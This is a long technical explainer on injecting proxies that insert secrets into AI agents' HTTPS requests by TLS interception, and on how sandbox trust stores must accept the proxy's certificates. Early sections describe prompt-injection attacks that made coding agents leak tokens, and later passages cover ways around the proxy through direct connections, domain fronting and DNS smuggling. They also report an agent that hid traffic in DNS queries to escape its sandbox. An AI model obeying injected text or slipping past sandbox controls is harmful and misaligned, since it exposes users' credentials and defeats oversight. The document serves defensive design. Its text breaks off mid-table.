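# TLS interception by proxies that add secrets to an AI agent's encrypted requests

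## Why would a proxy add an agent's secrets, and what does encryption hide from it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files and calling online services. Most of those services require a secret with every request, usually an API key or an access token. Several systems now let the agent call these services without giving it the secret. The agent runs in a sandbox, which is a container, virtual machine or restricted process with limited access to the computer around it. It holds a placeholder string that is useless if stolen. A proxy outside the sandbox, called an injecting proxy, replaces the placeholder with the real secret as the request goes out.

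Encryption makes it difficult for a proxy to add secrets to an agent's requests. Nearly all these requests travel over TLS (Transport Layer Security), which encrypts a connection, detects tampering and authenticates the server. A proxy that only relays an encrypted request can neither read nor change it. Proxies that inject secrets therefore often rely on TLS interception. The proxy ends the agent's TLS connection itself, reads the plaintext and opens a second TLS connection to the real server. Organisations have long used the same technique, called TLS inspection, to examine their own users' traffic.

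### A coding agent and its GitHub token

A coding agent might be asked to fix a failing test in a private GitHub repository and then open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the fix. To open it, the agent sends an HTTPS request (HTTP carried over TLS) to api.github.com, with a token in the Authorization header. GitHub accepts the token from whoever sends it, so a copy works from any computer until the token expires or someone revokes it.

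A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so a stranger who gets text into that stream can sometimes steer the agent, which is called prompt injection. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists five places where such text can reach a coding agent: the README file, an instruction file called AGENTS.md that loads automatically, stored prompt templates known as skill files, comments in the source code, and the output of commands the agent runs. The agent has to read at least some of these to fix the test.

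Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, measured how often this kind of steering works. They gave agents ordinary debugging tasks involving a server that an attacker controlled, and hid instructions in the server's error messages. An API key that the researchers had planted reached the attacker's endpoint in 94% of trials. That figure comes from five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that are well below the level of the best models of late 2026 and ran in a bare research harness. Commercial coding agents resisted the attacks more often, but the attacks still succeeded 61% of the time against OpenAI's Codex and 59% against Anthropic's Claude Code.

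Researchers have found many cases of the problem on GitHub. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran agents from four providers in real GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs that start when someone opens a pull request or an issue. The agents held a repository token while they read contributions from outsiders, and no maintainer approved the run first. Every provider had at least one serious flaw in the configurations tested. In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted 4,174 GitHub workflows that an outsider could hijack, for example to leak credentials.

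In April 2026, SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* described related attacks in which text in GitHub comments and titles made three vendors' agents reveal keys and tokens. Anthropic and Google added mitigations. Aonan Guan, the researcher who found the flaws, objected that the cause remained because the agents still had powerful tools and live secrets in the same runtime that processed text from strangers.

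### Taking the token out of the sandbox

With an injecting proxy, the agent no longer holds the secret. Anthropic designs its models to resist prompt injection, but still recommends a proxy outside the agent's security boundary that adds credentials to outgoing requests. Loganathan (2026) explains in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* that an agent needs the effect of a credential, "not possession of the credential itself". For example, an agent can make an authenticated pull request on GitHub without knowing the token.

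The agent could send its request without a credential and let the proxy add one. Placeholders exist mostly because the software that sends the agent's requests expects a credential. In *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, simedw, an engineer at the company V7, sets variables such as ANTHROPIC_API_KEY to a dummy value because the providers' client libraries crash at start-up without one. Some programs also check the key's format, so the dummy must match it.

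A placeholder can also mark where the secret belongs. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes both approaches in one product. For services that Docker Sandboxes supports directly, including GitHub, the agent sees only a fixed marker such as "proxy-managed", and the proxy overwrites the authentication header of any request to a matching domain. For other services, Docker generates a random placeholder, and the proxy replaces it wherever it appears in the headers the user chose.

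An attacker who steals everything in the sandbox then gets very little. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a similar design for the Hermes agent, in which the attacker would get tokens that work only behind the trusted proxy.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a case almost identical to the GitHub one. On 27 September 2026, they ran code in a sandbox that called api.github.com without supplying an Authorization header, and GitHub returned an authenticated identity. They then looked for the token in the sandbox's 20 environment variables and at 12 file paths where credentials are commonly stored, but did not find it. To check whether the proxy would send the token to the wrong server, they also sent requests to three public services that echo back whatever they receive. The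 proxy did not send the token to any of them. The test consisted of 16 probes of a product made by the researchers' own company, so it shows that the arrangement can work but provides little evidence of how reliably it does.

The same researchers estimate, on their own rough scale, that moving the secret out of the runtime cuts the risk of someone finding a credential there from 20 to 4, but cuts the risk from an over-privileged credential only from 20 to 15. If the token has permission to delete a repository, a hijacked agent can ask for the deletion and the proxy will authenticate the request. However, the attacker can't take the token and use it later from elsewhere.

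Several vendors shipped this design in 2026. In April, Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* announced handlers that run outside the sandbox and add secrets to its requests, with GitHub as the first example. LangChain described its own proxy, for its LangSmith agent-building platform, in May. A sample rule in Loganathan's account adds a GitHub token to calls to api.github.com, but only when the path begins with /repos/ or is /user. Cloudflare's release included TLS interception, which a vendor would want for rules like LangSmith's because TLS hides the path of an HTTPS request.

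### Who trusts what

These systems assume that everything inside the sandbox may be hostile, including the agent, the packages it installs and the scripts it writes. They trust the proxy, the host machine it runs on and the store that holds the real secrets. Docker's trust boundary is the edge of a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The agent has full administrator rights inside the microVM. An attacker who controls the agent can therefore read every file, variable and process in the sandbox, so the only safe assumption is that any secret placed there is already exposed.

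Relying on settings inside the sandbox is equally unsafe. Most programs find a proxy through environment variables such as HTTPS_PROXY, but a program can ignore them, and simedw gives a few lines of Python that bypass the proxy by opening a direct connection. In the V7 system, firewall rules outside the container accept only packets sent to the proxy's address and port. They also drop DNS queries, which turn host names into network addresses, because an agent could smuggle data out in the names it looks up. The variables remain only to help programs that follow them find the proxy.

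The network beyond the host is also untrusted, so the proxy's own TLS connection to GitHub protects the token there. GitHub has to receive the token, so the design depends on GitHub keeping it safe. It also depends on the sandbox preventing the agent from breaking out onto the host, where the secrets are.

### What TLS protects

The current standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), is designed to ensure that only the two endpoints can read the data and that nobody can alter it undetected, even if an attacker controls the entire network between them. An injecting proxy sits on that network, so it is the kind of party TLS is meant to keep out.

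A connection begins with a handshake. The client, here the agent's HTTP library, sends a first message called the ClientHello, and the server replies with a ServerHello. Each message carries one half of a key agreement. In the classic version, Diffie–Hellman, both sides know a large prime p and a number g. The client picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p (the remainder after dividing by p). The server picks a secret b and sends g^b mod p. The client raises the server's value to the power a, the server raises the client's value to the power b, and both arrive at the same result:

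(g^b)^a = (g^a)^b = g^(ab) mod p

An eavesdropper sees g^a and g^b, but with well-chosen numbers, no publicly known method can practically compute g^(ab) from them. Current connections mostly use elliptic curves or newer methods instead, which also produce a shared secret that never crosses the network. Both sides derive their encryption keys from this secret and encrypt everything after the ServerHello.

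Key agreement gives the client a shared secret but doesn't prove who shares it. An impostor on the path could run one agreement with the client and another with the real server. To prevent this, TLS uses a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given server name. The server sends its leaf certificate, the one for api.github.com itself, and then a signature over the whole handshake, made with the matching private key. An impostor can copy the certificate, since GitHub sends it to every visitor, but can't produce the signature without the private key.

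The client must still verify the certificate. It relies on certificate authorities (CAs), key holders whose signature on a certificate makes clients accept it as proof of a server's identity. A CA may sign the leaf certificate directly, but usually it signs an intermediate certificate, whose holder signs the leaf. The client follows this chain of signatures upward, looking for a CA in its trust store, the list of CAs it accepts. Operating systems and some programming languages come with such a list. If the chain ends at a CA on the list and the name on the leaf matches the one the client requested, the client proceeds. Otherwise, it should close the connection.

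In general, any CA in the trust store can sign for any server name. GitHub buys its certificates from one CA, but a client that trusts a hundred CAs would normally accept a certificate for api.github.com from any of them. Interception depends on this. Team Poppyseed's *TLS Interception and SSL Inspection* explains that the intercepting software's own root certificate, the certificate at the top of a chain, must already be on the client.

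The TLS handshake usually exposes the name of the site the client is visiting. A single server often hosts many sites and must know which one the client wants before it can pick a certificate. Bortzmeyer (2026) compares this to the chicken and the egg, because the server needs the name before the two sides have keys to encrypt it. Clients therefore send the name in plaintext in the ClientHello, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). The standard *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, March 2026) lets a client encrypt the real ClientHello under a public key that the hosting provider publishes, and wrap it in an outer one with harmless values. An observer then learns the provider but not the site, unless an unencrypted DNS query or the server's address reveals the site.

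### What a relaying proxy can see

A client that uses a proxy for an unencrypted HTTP request sends it the whole request, which the proxy can read and edit before passing it on. HTTPS works differently. The client first sends the proxy a short request of its own:

`CONNECT api.github.com:443 HTTP/1.1`

The client's CONNECT request asks the proxy to open a connection to GitHub on port 443, the usual port for HTTPS. In its classic form, the request identifies the target only by host name and port, according to an IETF draft on replacing it. If the proxy agrees, it sends back a success code, and the connection becomes a tunnel as soon as the headers of that reply end, according to the rule Pardue quotes on a web standards mailing list. The HTTP standard, quoted on the test page *METHOD-CONNECT*, then limits the proxy to "blind forwarding of data, in both directions". The client now starts its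 TLS handshake with GitHub through the tunnel.

For the agent's pull request, the proxy's view divides like this:

| Part of the exchange | In the GitHub case | Can a relaying proxy see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Host and port in CONNECT | api.github.com, 443 | Yes |
| Server name in the ClientHello | api.github.com | Yes, unless the client encrypts it |
| Size and timing of the traffic | A few kilobytes out, a reply soon after | Yes, though padding can blur the sizes |
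| GitHub's certificate | Leaf and intermediates | No, under TLS 1.3 |
| Method and path | POST /repos/example-org/shop/pulls | No |
| Request headers | Authorization, with the placeholder | No |
| Request body | Title and description of the pull request | No |
| Response | Status, headers and body | No |

Some proxies receive no CONNECT request because the host's network rules redirect traffic to them from programs that aren't configured to use a proxy. These proxies can identify the destination server only by its address and the SNI.

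Even the visible host names may be misleading, because software in the sandbox writes them. Anthropic warns that its lightweight sandbox, whose proxy by default checks the host name without decrypting anything, is open to domain fronting. In domain fronting, the client gives a permitted name outside the encryption and requests a different site inside it. This works when one provider hosts both sites and routes requests by the inner name.

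A relaying proxy can allow or block api.github.com as a whole, but it cannot distinguish a pull request from a deletion or find the placeholder. The proxy can read the headers of the CONNECT request, and V7 uses one of them to identify which agent run is calling. Adding the GitHub token there would not work because those headers never reach GitHub. The token has to go into the Authorization header inside the tunnel, but GitHub's end of the connection will reject any encrypted bytes that the proxy changes.

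## Why must the proxy end the encrypted connection, and how does it do so?

### Why the proxy has no session keys

To add the real token to the agent's request, a relaying proxy would have to decrypt the request, edit it and encrypt it again. This requires the session keys, which the client and GitHub derive anew for each connection. The proxy can read the public values in their key agreement, g^a and g^b, but it doesn't have the secret numbers a and b, so it can't derive the keys.

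Older versions of TLS offered a way around this called static RSA, in which the client encrypted a starting secret under the public key in the server's certificate. Anyone with a copy of the server's private key could recover that secret and read the connection without taking part in it. TLS 1.3 dropped this mode. Its key agreement is normally ephemeral, which means both sides pick new secret numbers for each connection, and Rescorla's 2026 revision of the standard forbids reusing them. A proxy that only relays the connection therefore could not decrypt the agent's request even with GitHub's private key. A client can also resume an earlier connection with a key saved from it, but a proxy that only relayed that connection has no copy of the key.

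The proxy could instead replace each side's half of the key agreement with its own, giving it a separate set of keys with each side, but the client would detect this when checking GitHub's signature over the handshake. The signature covers a hash of the messages so far, including the client's first message as GitHub received it. The client computes its own hash from the messages it sent and received. If the proxy has altered either half, the two hashes differ, the signature check fails, and the client must end the handshake.

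### Changing the request without the keys

A proxy might be able to replace a placeholder with the real token without reading the request. The proxy generates the placeholder, so it has the exact characters and can make them as long as the token. HTTP libraries write their headers in a predictable order, so the proxy can often calculate the placeholder's position. It then only has to change one known string into another of the same length, and some types of encryption allow that without the key.

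For example, in AES-GCM, a common cipher in TLS, the sender encrypts a counter (1, 2, 3 and so on) with the session key to produce random-looking bytes called the keystream. The sender then combines the keystream with the message by XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Applying the same value twice cancels it out, so the receiver decrypts by XORing with the keystream again.

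Let P be the placeholder, S the secret and C the encrypted placeholder. Then C = P ⊕ keystream, and the proxy can compute

C ⊕ P ⊕ S = (P ⊕ keystream) ⊕ P ⊕ S = S ⊕ keystream

The result is exactly what the client would have sent if it had encrypted the secret. The example below changes FAKE into REAL, using keystream bytes from a test case in McGrew and Viega's *The Galois/Counter Mode of Operation (GCM)*. The bytes are in hexadecimal.

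| Value | Bytes | Who can compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| P, the text FAKE | 46 41 4b 45 | Client, proxy |
| Keystream | 03 88 da ce | Client, server; the proxy too for these bytes, as C ⊕ P |
| C = P ⊕ keystream | 45 c9 91 8b | Client; the proxy sees it pass |
| P ⊕ S, where S is REAL | 14 04 0a 09 | Proxy |
| C ⊕ P ⊕ S | 51 cd 9b 82 | Proxy |
| The same, decrypted | 52 45 41 4c, the text REAL | Server, proxy |

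McGrew and Viega noted that counter encryption gives no protection against this kind of bit-flipping, so GCM adds an authentication tag to provide that protection. Without the tag, an injecting proxy could modify the encrypted traffic directly and would need no certificate. In TLS the tag is 128 bits long and travels with each record, the unit in which TLS sends data.

The tag depends on a secret value H, which both ends get by encrypting a block of zeros under the session key. GCM cuts its input into 16-byte blocks X1 to Xm, which cover the record's header, the ciphertext and their lengths. It treats each block as an element of a finite field in which addition is XOR, and writes multiplication in that field as •. NIST's *Special Publication 800-38D*, the US government's specification of GCM, gives the hash at the centre of the calculation. With E standing for one more block of keystream,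 the tag is

T = (X1 • H^m) ⊕ (X2 • H^(m−1)) ⊕ … ⊕ (Xm • H) ⊕ E

Suppose the swap changes block number j by D, which is P ⊕ S with zeros in the rest of the block. The correct tag for the altered record is then

T′ = T ⊕ (D • H^(m−j+1))

The proxy has T and D but not H, so it can't compute the correction. In the FAKE example, the input is one block of ciphertext and one block of lengths, so the correction is D • H². Every possible H gives a different correction in this case, so a guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right, or about 1 in 3 × 10^38.

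Ericsson's *Comments on NIST SP 800-38D* (2025) pointed out that the chance of forging a GCM tag grows with the length of the input and with earlier attempts. The largest TLS record has about a thousand blocks, so at most about a thousand values of H can make any one guessed tag correct, and the chance is still only about 1 in 2^118. The proxy gets only one attempt per connection, because a server that fails to decrypt a record must close the connection, and the next one has new keys.

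A different cipher would not help, because TLS 1.3 allows only ciphers that authenticate as well as encrypt. Changing the length of the record fails too, because the authentication tag covers the header that contains the length.

### The three premises

When the client itself speaks TLS to the server and the token belongs inside the encrypted request, only a party with the session keys can insert the token. A proxy outside the client can't reach the client's memory or keys, so it must get session keys by being one end of the connection.

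All three premises hold for the pull request. GitHub's command-line tool and most libraries connect to https://api.github.com without special configuration. The proxy is outside the sandbox because everything inside may be hostile. GitHub reads the token from the Authorization header, which TLS encrypts. A system that drops any of these premises may be able to add the secret without interception, and several systems do this.

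### One request, step by step

The proxy must therefore act as the server in one TLS connection and the client in another. Each connection has its own session keys, called the client-side keys and the upstream keys below. kz-proxy, an open-source injecting proxy written in Rust, is small enough that one source file contains the whole procedure. The walkthrough follows the pull request through a proxy of that kind and notes where other products differ.

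| After this step | Client in the sandbox | Proxy | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONNECT | Placeholder, CA certificate | Real token, CA private key | Private key for its own certificate |
| ClientHello | Adds its secret number a | No change | No change |
| Minting the leaf | No change | Adds the leaf's private key | No change |
| Client's check | Client-side keys | Client-side keys | No session keys |
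| Upstream handshake | Client-side keys | Client-side keys and upstream keys | Upstream keys |

Before the agent starts, the proxy generates a key pair for its own certificate authority (CA) and uses it to sign a CA certificate. The certificate goes into the sandbox's trust store, and the private key stays with the proxy. kz-proxy creates a new CA for each sandbox. The product that Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes does the same and keeps the private key only in memory.

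The client first asks the proxy for a tunnel to api.github.com on port 443. The proxy can then check the host against its allowlist. In the Hermes design described by Nous Research, the proxy answers a request for any host not on the list with an HTTP 403 error, before any data leaves the machine. If the host is allowed, the proxy reports success. It then departs from the HTTP standard, which prescribes blind forwarding for a tunnel. kz-proxy sends the success reply before it has contacted GitHub.

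The client then sends its ClientHello, which contains g^a and usually the server name api.github.com. An intercepting proxy answers this message itself instead of passing it on to GitHub, as a relaying proxy would.

To answer, the proxy needs a certificate for api.github.com. kz-proxy generates a fresh key pair, writes the host name into a new leaf certificate and signs it with the CA's private key. It repeats this for every tunnel, even to the same host.

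The proxy sends its own half of the key agreement, the new leaf certificate, and a signature over the handshake made with the leaf's private key. The certificate and signature pass the client's usual checks because the proxy's CA is in the client's trust store. The client and the proxy now share the client-side keys, which GitHub does not have.

Next, the client encrypts its request with the client-side keys, and the proxy decrypts it. The proxy can now read everything that the tunnel hid from a relaying proxy, including the path and the Authorization header with its placeholder.

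The proxy compares the request with its rules. fnox is a secrets tool with a built-in proxy, and its documentation, *Credential proxy*, gives a sample rule. The rule permits a GitHub token only in the Authorization header of GET, POST or PATCH requests to api.github.com, and only under a given repository path. An agent can therefore open a pull request in a permitted repository, but a hijacked agent couldn't use this rule to delete the repository, because that takes a DELETE request.

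Path rules are easy to get wrong because the proxy and the server may interpret the same path differently. Some servers decode `%2F`, an encoded slash, before they decide what the request refers to, so fnox refuses paths that contain it whenever a rule restricts the path. The host can also be ambiguous. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a sandbox whose automated tests found a serious fault, which Ghosh has fixed. A client opened a tunnel to a permitted host and then, inside it, requested a full URL at another site. The proxy's check missed the second host name, and the proxy forwarded the request with the real secret in it. If the permitted host's front-end server had routed the request by that URL, the other site could have received the secret.

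Once a rule matches, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the secret, but proxies differ in where they do this. kz-proxy replaces it in the headers, the URL and the body, then recalculates the Content-Length header because the body may have grown. fnox replaces it only in one named header or query parameter, and refuses the request if the placeholder appears anywhere else. This is safer because an agent could otherwise put the placeholder in the text of a GitHub issue, and GitHub would publish the token.

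The proxy can fetch the secret after the request arrives. LangChain lets its customers register a callback, a web address that the LangSmith proxy contacts when it needs a credential. The customer's service returns the headers to add, and the proxy caches them for a specified time. If the service fails, the proxy rejects the sandbox's request instead of sending it without a credential.

Some services require more than a replaced string. Amazon Web Services (AWS) expects a signature over the request, computed with a secret key that is never sent. A proxy that only swaps strings can't produce this signature, and Nous Research lists AWS among the services its design doesn't cover. LangChain says the LangSmith proxy does cover it. The AWS software in the sandbox signs the request with a dummy key, and the proxy replaces that signature with a real one. The proxy must read the request to compute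 the signature, so the bit-flipping trick would have failed here even without an authentication tag.

kz-proxy connects to GitHub only after it has rewritten the request. It acts as an ordinary TLS client and generates a new secret number, and GitHub answers with its genuine certificate. The proxy has to check that certificate because the client in the sandbox never sees it. kz-proxy checks it against a built-in list of public CAs. After the handshake, the proxy and GitHub share the upstream keys. If the handshake fails, the agent's program gets an HTTP "bad gateway" message instead of the TLS error that a direct connection would have given.

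The proxy encrypts the edited request with the upstream keys and sends it. GitHub finds a valid token and creates the pull request.

GitHub encrypts its response with the upstream keys. The proxy decrypts it, encrypts it again with the client-side keys and returns it to the client. A server may repeat parts of a request in its reply, for example in an error message, so this is the proxy's last chance to keep the token out of the sandbox. kz-proxy returns the response without looking for secrets. fnox replaces any secret it finds with the placeholder. Tracekit Box overwrites secrets with text of the same length, which keeps the stated length of the response correct. It also asks servers for uncompressed responses so that it can search them. But Ghosh's tests found that a response with an invalid status code below 100 got through unsearched, which Ghosh also fixed.

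### How much time interception adds

Few measurements of the delay added by the proxy have been published. Ghosh ran an end-to-end test in which a program in the sandbox sent a placeholder and a test server on the same host received the real secret. The test took 0.10 seconds, including the time to start the program inside a virtual machine. A test that only ran a command there took 0.06 seconds. Ghosh didn't benchmark the proxy itself, so these figures give at most a rough idea of its share of the time.

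A full TLS 1.3 handshake takes one round trip before the client can send its request. The handshake between the client and the proxy is usually quick because the two are close together, often on the same machine. The proxy's handshake with GitHub takes about as long as the client's own would have. For a single request, interception therefore adds mostly computation: one more key agreement, a new leaf certificate and a second round of encryption.

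Implementation choices can add far more delay than that. Most HTTP clients keep a connection open and send many requests over it. kz-proxy accepts several requests over one client connection but opens a new upstream connection for each. Setting up TCP, the transport beneath TLS, takes one round trip, and the TLS handshake takes another. If a round trip to GitHub takes 50 milliseconds, every request after the first is about 100 milliseconds slower than it would be on a reused connection. An agent that makes 200 calls one after another would take about 20 seconds longer.

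Buffering adds a further delay. kz-proxy waits for the complete request body before it contacts the server, so a large upload crosses the two connections one after the other instead of at the same time. fnox also holds request bodies in memory, with a limit of 10 MiB unless the user raises it, but it passes responses on as they arrive. Language models send their answers piece by piece, so an agent would notice delayed responses much more than delayed requests.

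### Explicit and transparent proxies

The walkthrough began with a CONNECT request, which a client sends only if it has been configured to use the proxy. This kind of proxy is called explicit, and its address is usually set in the HTTPS_PROXY environment variable. Hermes, fnox, kz-proxy and Tracekit Box all work this way. With a transparent proxy, the client doesn't need the proxy's address. It tries to connect directly to GitHub, and the network outside the sandbox redirects the connection to the proxy. LangChain and Cloudflare describe their proxies as transparent.

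The main weakness of explicit proxies is that programs can ignore the variable. fnox's developers tested curl, wget, Python, Node, Go and git on Linux, and all used the proxy. With the proxy variables removed, Node connected directly, and the real server received the placeholder. The secret was safe, but the call would have failed at any service that checks credentials. A firewall can block such direct connections, as V7's does, but the call still fails. A transparent proxy intercepts the connection so that the call works.

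An explicit proxy gets the host name from the client's CONNECT request, so it can create the leaf certificate before the handshake starts. A transparent proxy at first has only a network address, which many sites may share, so it must wait for the host name in the ClientHello. LangChain explains that the LangSmith proxy drops HTTPS connections to bare IP addresses because they don't give it a name. A client that encrypts its ClientHello creates the same difficulty, because the proxy can then read only the outer name, not the real destination's.

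An explicit proxy can compare the host in the agent's CONNECT request with the server name in its ClientHello. According to Ghosh, Tracekit Box requires the two to be the same and refuses encrypted ClientHellos. An agent therefore can't ask for a tunnel to a permitted host and then start a TLS handshake for a different one.

The two designs also handle name lookups differently. A client with an explicit proxy sends the host name and leaves the lookup to the proxy, so the sandbox needs no DNS. Tracekit Box takes advantage of this by giving its virtual machine no network card. The host looks up each name once, refuses private addresses and connects to the address it has just checked. Behind a transparent proxy, the client needs an address before it can connect, so the sandbox must answer DNS queries. Ghosh mentions an incident that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which one of its research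 agents, confined to a sandbox during training, contacted an outside chatbot by hiding its traffic in DNS queries, which the network filter didn't cover.

Both designs handle only TCP traffic. The newest version of HTTP runs over QUIC, an encrypted transport built on UDP instead of TCP. LangChain says the LangSmith sandbox drops all UDP traffic. Programs that try QUIC first must therefore fall back to TCP, where the proxy can intercept their traffic.

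fnox has an option that combines features of both designs. On Linux, it can ask the kernel to stop every attempt by the agent's programs to open a connection. If a program is trying to reach the proxy, fnox opens that connection and hands it over, and any other attempt fails. The programs must still be configured to use the proxy, but none of them can get around it.

### Choosing between decryption and passthrough

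An agent contacts many hosts that need no secret, such as package registries and documentation sites. The proxy has nothing to add to these requests, so it can relay the connections without decrypting them, which is called passthrough. The client then completes its TLS handshake with the real server and checks that server's certificate itself.

The proxy has to choose whether to decrypt a connection before it answers the ClientHello. If it forwards the client's original message, the real server replies and the proxy never gets the session keys. If it answers the message itself, it becomes one end of the connection and can't hand the connection over to the server later. It can therefore base the choice only on the host name, address and port, because the method and path arrive later, in the encrypted request. A rule that adds a token under a single path of api.github.com thus forces the proxy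 to decrypt every request to that host.

| System and setting | Which HTTPS hosts does it decrypt? | What happens to the others? |
|---|---|---|
| LangSmith (LangChain) | Hosts that match a rule or callback | Passthrough, unless an access list blocks them |
| fnox, strict (default) | Hosts with a rule | Refusal, except for listed domains, which get passthrough |
| fnox, permissive | Hosts with a rule | Passthrough |
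| Tracekit Box, "bound" (default) (Ghosh) | Hosts with a secret assigned to them | Passthrough for hosts on the allowlist; a person must approve the rest |
| Tracekit Box, "all" (Ghosh) | Every host on the allowlist | Refusal |
| Cloudflare Sandboxes | HTTPS traffic in general | The announcement mentions no passthrough; an allowlist can block hosts |

LangSmith, fnox and Tracekit Box in its default mode decrypt traffic to a host only if they have a credential to add to it. They differ mainly in how they treat unlisted hosts. LangSmith's proxy lets the sandbox reach any public host name unless the customer sets an access list or LangSmith restricts the customer's organisation, as it does by default below its Enterprise tier. fnox refuses connections to unlisted hosts, and Tracekit Box holds them for up to two minutes while it waits for a person to decide.

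In Cloudflare's design, customers write small programs called handlers, which receive outgoing requests as readable HTTP and can change, answer or block them. A handler can run for one host or for all hosts. It needs the plaintext of every request it handles, whether or not it adds a secret.

To protect a secret, the proxy only needs to decrypt connections to the hosts that receive one. On a passthrough connection, the agent can leak the placeholder but not the token, because the proxy never inserts the token there. Tracekit Box's "all" mode decrypts every connection for other purposes, such as blocking a placeholder sent to the wrong host. Such a request may be an early sign that someone has hijacked the agent. However, Ghosh notes that clients with certificate pinning stop working in this mode.

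Passthrough also leaves less of a record. fnox logs the method, host and path of each request it decrypts, but logs nothing about the connections it relays. Tracekit Box records the host and port of every connection, but not what the agent sent. The agent could upload the whole private repository to a permitted host over passthrough, and the proxy would see only the host name and the amount of data. Domain fronting also remains possible, because the proxy compares only the unencrypted server names.

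## How does software in the sandbox come to trust the proxy's certificates?

Interception works only for clients whose trust store contains the proxy's CA. A sandbox usually has several trust stores because many programs keep their own, so adding the CA to one rarely covers everything the agent runs.

### One machine, many trust stores

Nextstrain, an open-source project that tracks the evolution of pathogens, has software in several languages. Its guide *CA certificate trust stores* describes the stores that this software reads. The operating system's store is a set of files read by the OpenSSL library on Linux, the Keychain on macOS, and the Certificate Store on Windows. Many programs instead use their own copy of the list that Mozilla maintains for Firefox. Each Docker container also has its own OpenSSL store, so adding a CA on the host doesn't make programs in the container trust it.

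In the Python forum thread *Can connect to URL with curl but not with requests*, a user added a certificate to the operating system's store on Linux Mint. Curl could then connect, but Python's requests library still could not. The user suspected that requests was reading a separate list from a package called certifi. Pointing requests at the system's list gave the same error, although that list contained the new certificate. Someone else got this approach to work, so the user's machine probably had a second problem.

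Some settings add a CA to a program's list, but others replace the list:

| Software | Default source of CAs | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian and Ubuntu | Files under /etc/ssl/certs | `update-ca-certificates` | Adds |
| OpenSSL, Python's `ssl` module | A default file and a default directory | `SSL_CERT_FILE` | Replaces the file, not the directory |
| curl | Depends on the build | `CURL_CA_BUNDLE` or `SSL_CERT_FILE` | Replaces the default file |
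| Python's requests | certifi, a copy of Mozilla's list | `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE`, or else `CURL_CA_BUNDLE` | Replaces |
| AWS command-line tool | certifi, or its own list | `AWS_CA_BUNDLE`, or else `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` | Replaces |
| Node.js | Usually a built-in copy of Mozilla's list | `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` | Adds |
| Go | The operating system's store | `SSL_CERT_FILE` | Replaces the file, not the directory |
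| Java | A file called cacerts | `keytool -importcert` | Adds |
| Java | The same file | `javax.net.ssl.trustStore` | Replaces |
| Deno | A built-in copy of Mozilla's list | `DENO_CERT` | Adds |
| Nextclade, a Rust program | The operating system's store and a built-in list | `SSL_CERT_FILE` | Replaces only the first |

**OpenSSL and curl.** OpenSSL combines the CAs from its default file and its default directory, so a user who wants to remove all the public CAs must override both, with SSL_CERT_FILE and SSL_CERT_DIR. curl can use any of several TLS libraries, so two copies of the same curl version may read different CA stores. Running `curl -v` against an HTTPS site usually shows which store that copy reads, according to curl's *TLS Certificate Verification*. On Windows, curl often uses Schannel, the system's TLS library, and curl's *--cacert* notes that CURL_CA_BUNDLE then has no effect.

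The Node.js manual describes several ways NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS can fail. Node reads the variable only when a process starts, so setting it later doesn't help a program that is already running. If the file it names is missing or malformed, Node prints one warning and continues without the extra CAs. A program that passes its own list of CAs in the `ca` option gets neither the built-in CAs nor the extra ones. SSL_CERT_FILE has no effect unless Node is using OpenSSL's store or, on Linux, the system store. According to a Node.js guide for corporate networks, setting NODE_USE_SYSTEM_CA=1 adds the operating system's CAs to the built-in list, starting with versions 22.19.0 and 24.6.0.

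Programs written in Go have long followed SSL_CERT_FILE on Linux, and according to the Go 1.27 release notes, the variable now works on macOS and Windows too. The change comes with the compiler's standard library, so tools built with an older version of Go still ignore the variable on those two systems. The source code of Go's *crypto/x509* shows no default certificate file or directory for macOS, so setting SSL_CERT_FILE on a Mac replaces the whole list of trusted certificates, while on Linux the default directory remains in use.

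**Java.** The Java virtual machine doesn't read the environment variables that tools like curl use. An administrator can use Java's keytool program to add the proxy's CA to cacerts, the default list of trusted CAs, or start Java with the javax.net.ssl.trustStore property pointing to another file. That file replaces the default list, so it needs to include the public CAs too. The JAVA_TOOL_OPTIONS environment variable can pass the property to every Java program in the sandbox.

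A Rust program may read the operating system's certificate store, carry its own list of CAs or do both. Nextclade, Nextstrain's tool for analysing viral genomes, does both. Setting SSL_CERT_FILE changes only the operating-system part, and the built-in CAs remain. Nextclade's own variable, NEXTCLADE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS, adds CAs. Versions 3.8.2 and earlier had neither setting. A program like that rejects the proxy's certificate whatever the user installs, much as a program with certificate pinning would.

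The advice on Rust programs is inconsistent. AgentProxy (2026), a local proxy that masks secrets in agents' prompts, warns that Rust agents using the rustls-native-certs library need the CA in the operating system's store. But Nextclade uses the same library, and Nextstrain's guide says SSL_CERT_FILE works with it on every platform. Installing the CA in the operating system's store should work for these programs either way.

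### How a replaced list breaks passthrough

The open-source injecting proxy sproxy shows why it matters whether a setting adds to a program's trusted certificates or replaces them. It uses the popular interception tool mitmproxy, which creates a CA on its first run. sproxy sets NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS, REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE, SSL_CERT_FILE and other variables to the path of that CA's certificate file. It also lets the user name passthrough hosts, mainly for programs that pin certificates.

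Suppose the coding agent opens its pull request at api.github.com, which sproxy intercepts, and downloads test data from data.example.org, which the user has listed for passthrough. For data.example.org, the client receives the server's genuine certificate, signed by a public CA. The documented settings lead to these results:

| Client in the sandbox | CAs it accepts | api.github.com (intercepted) | data.example.org (passthrough) |
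|---|---|---|---|
| Python with requests | The proxy's only | Works | Certificate error |
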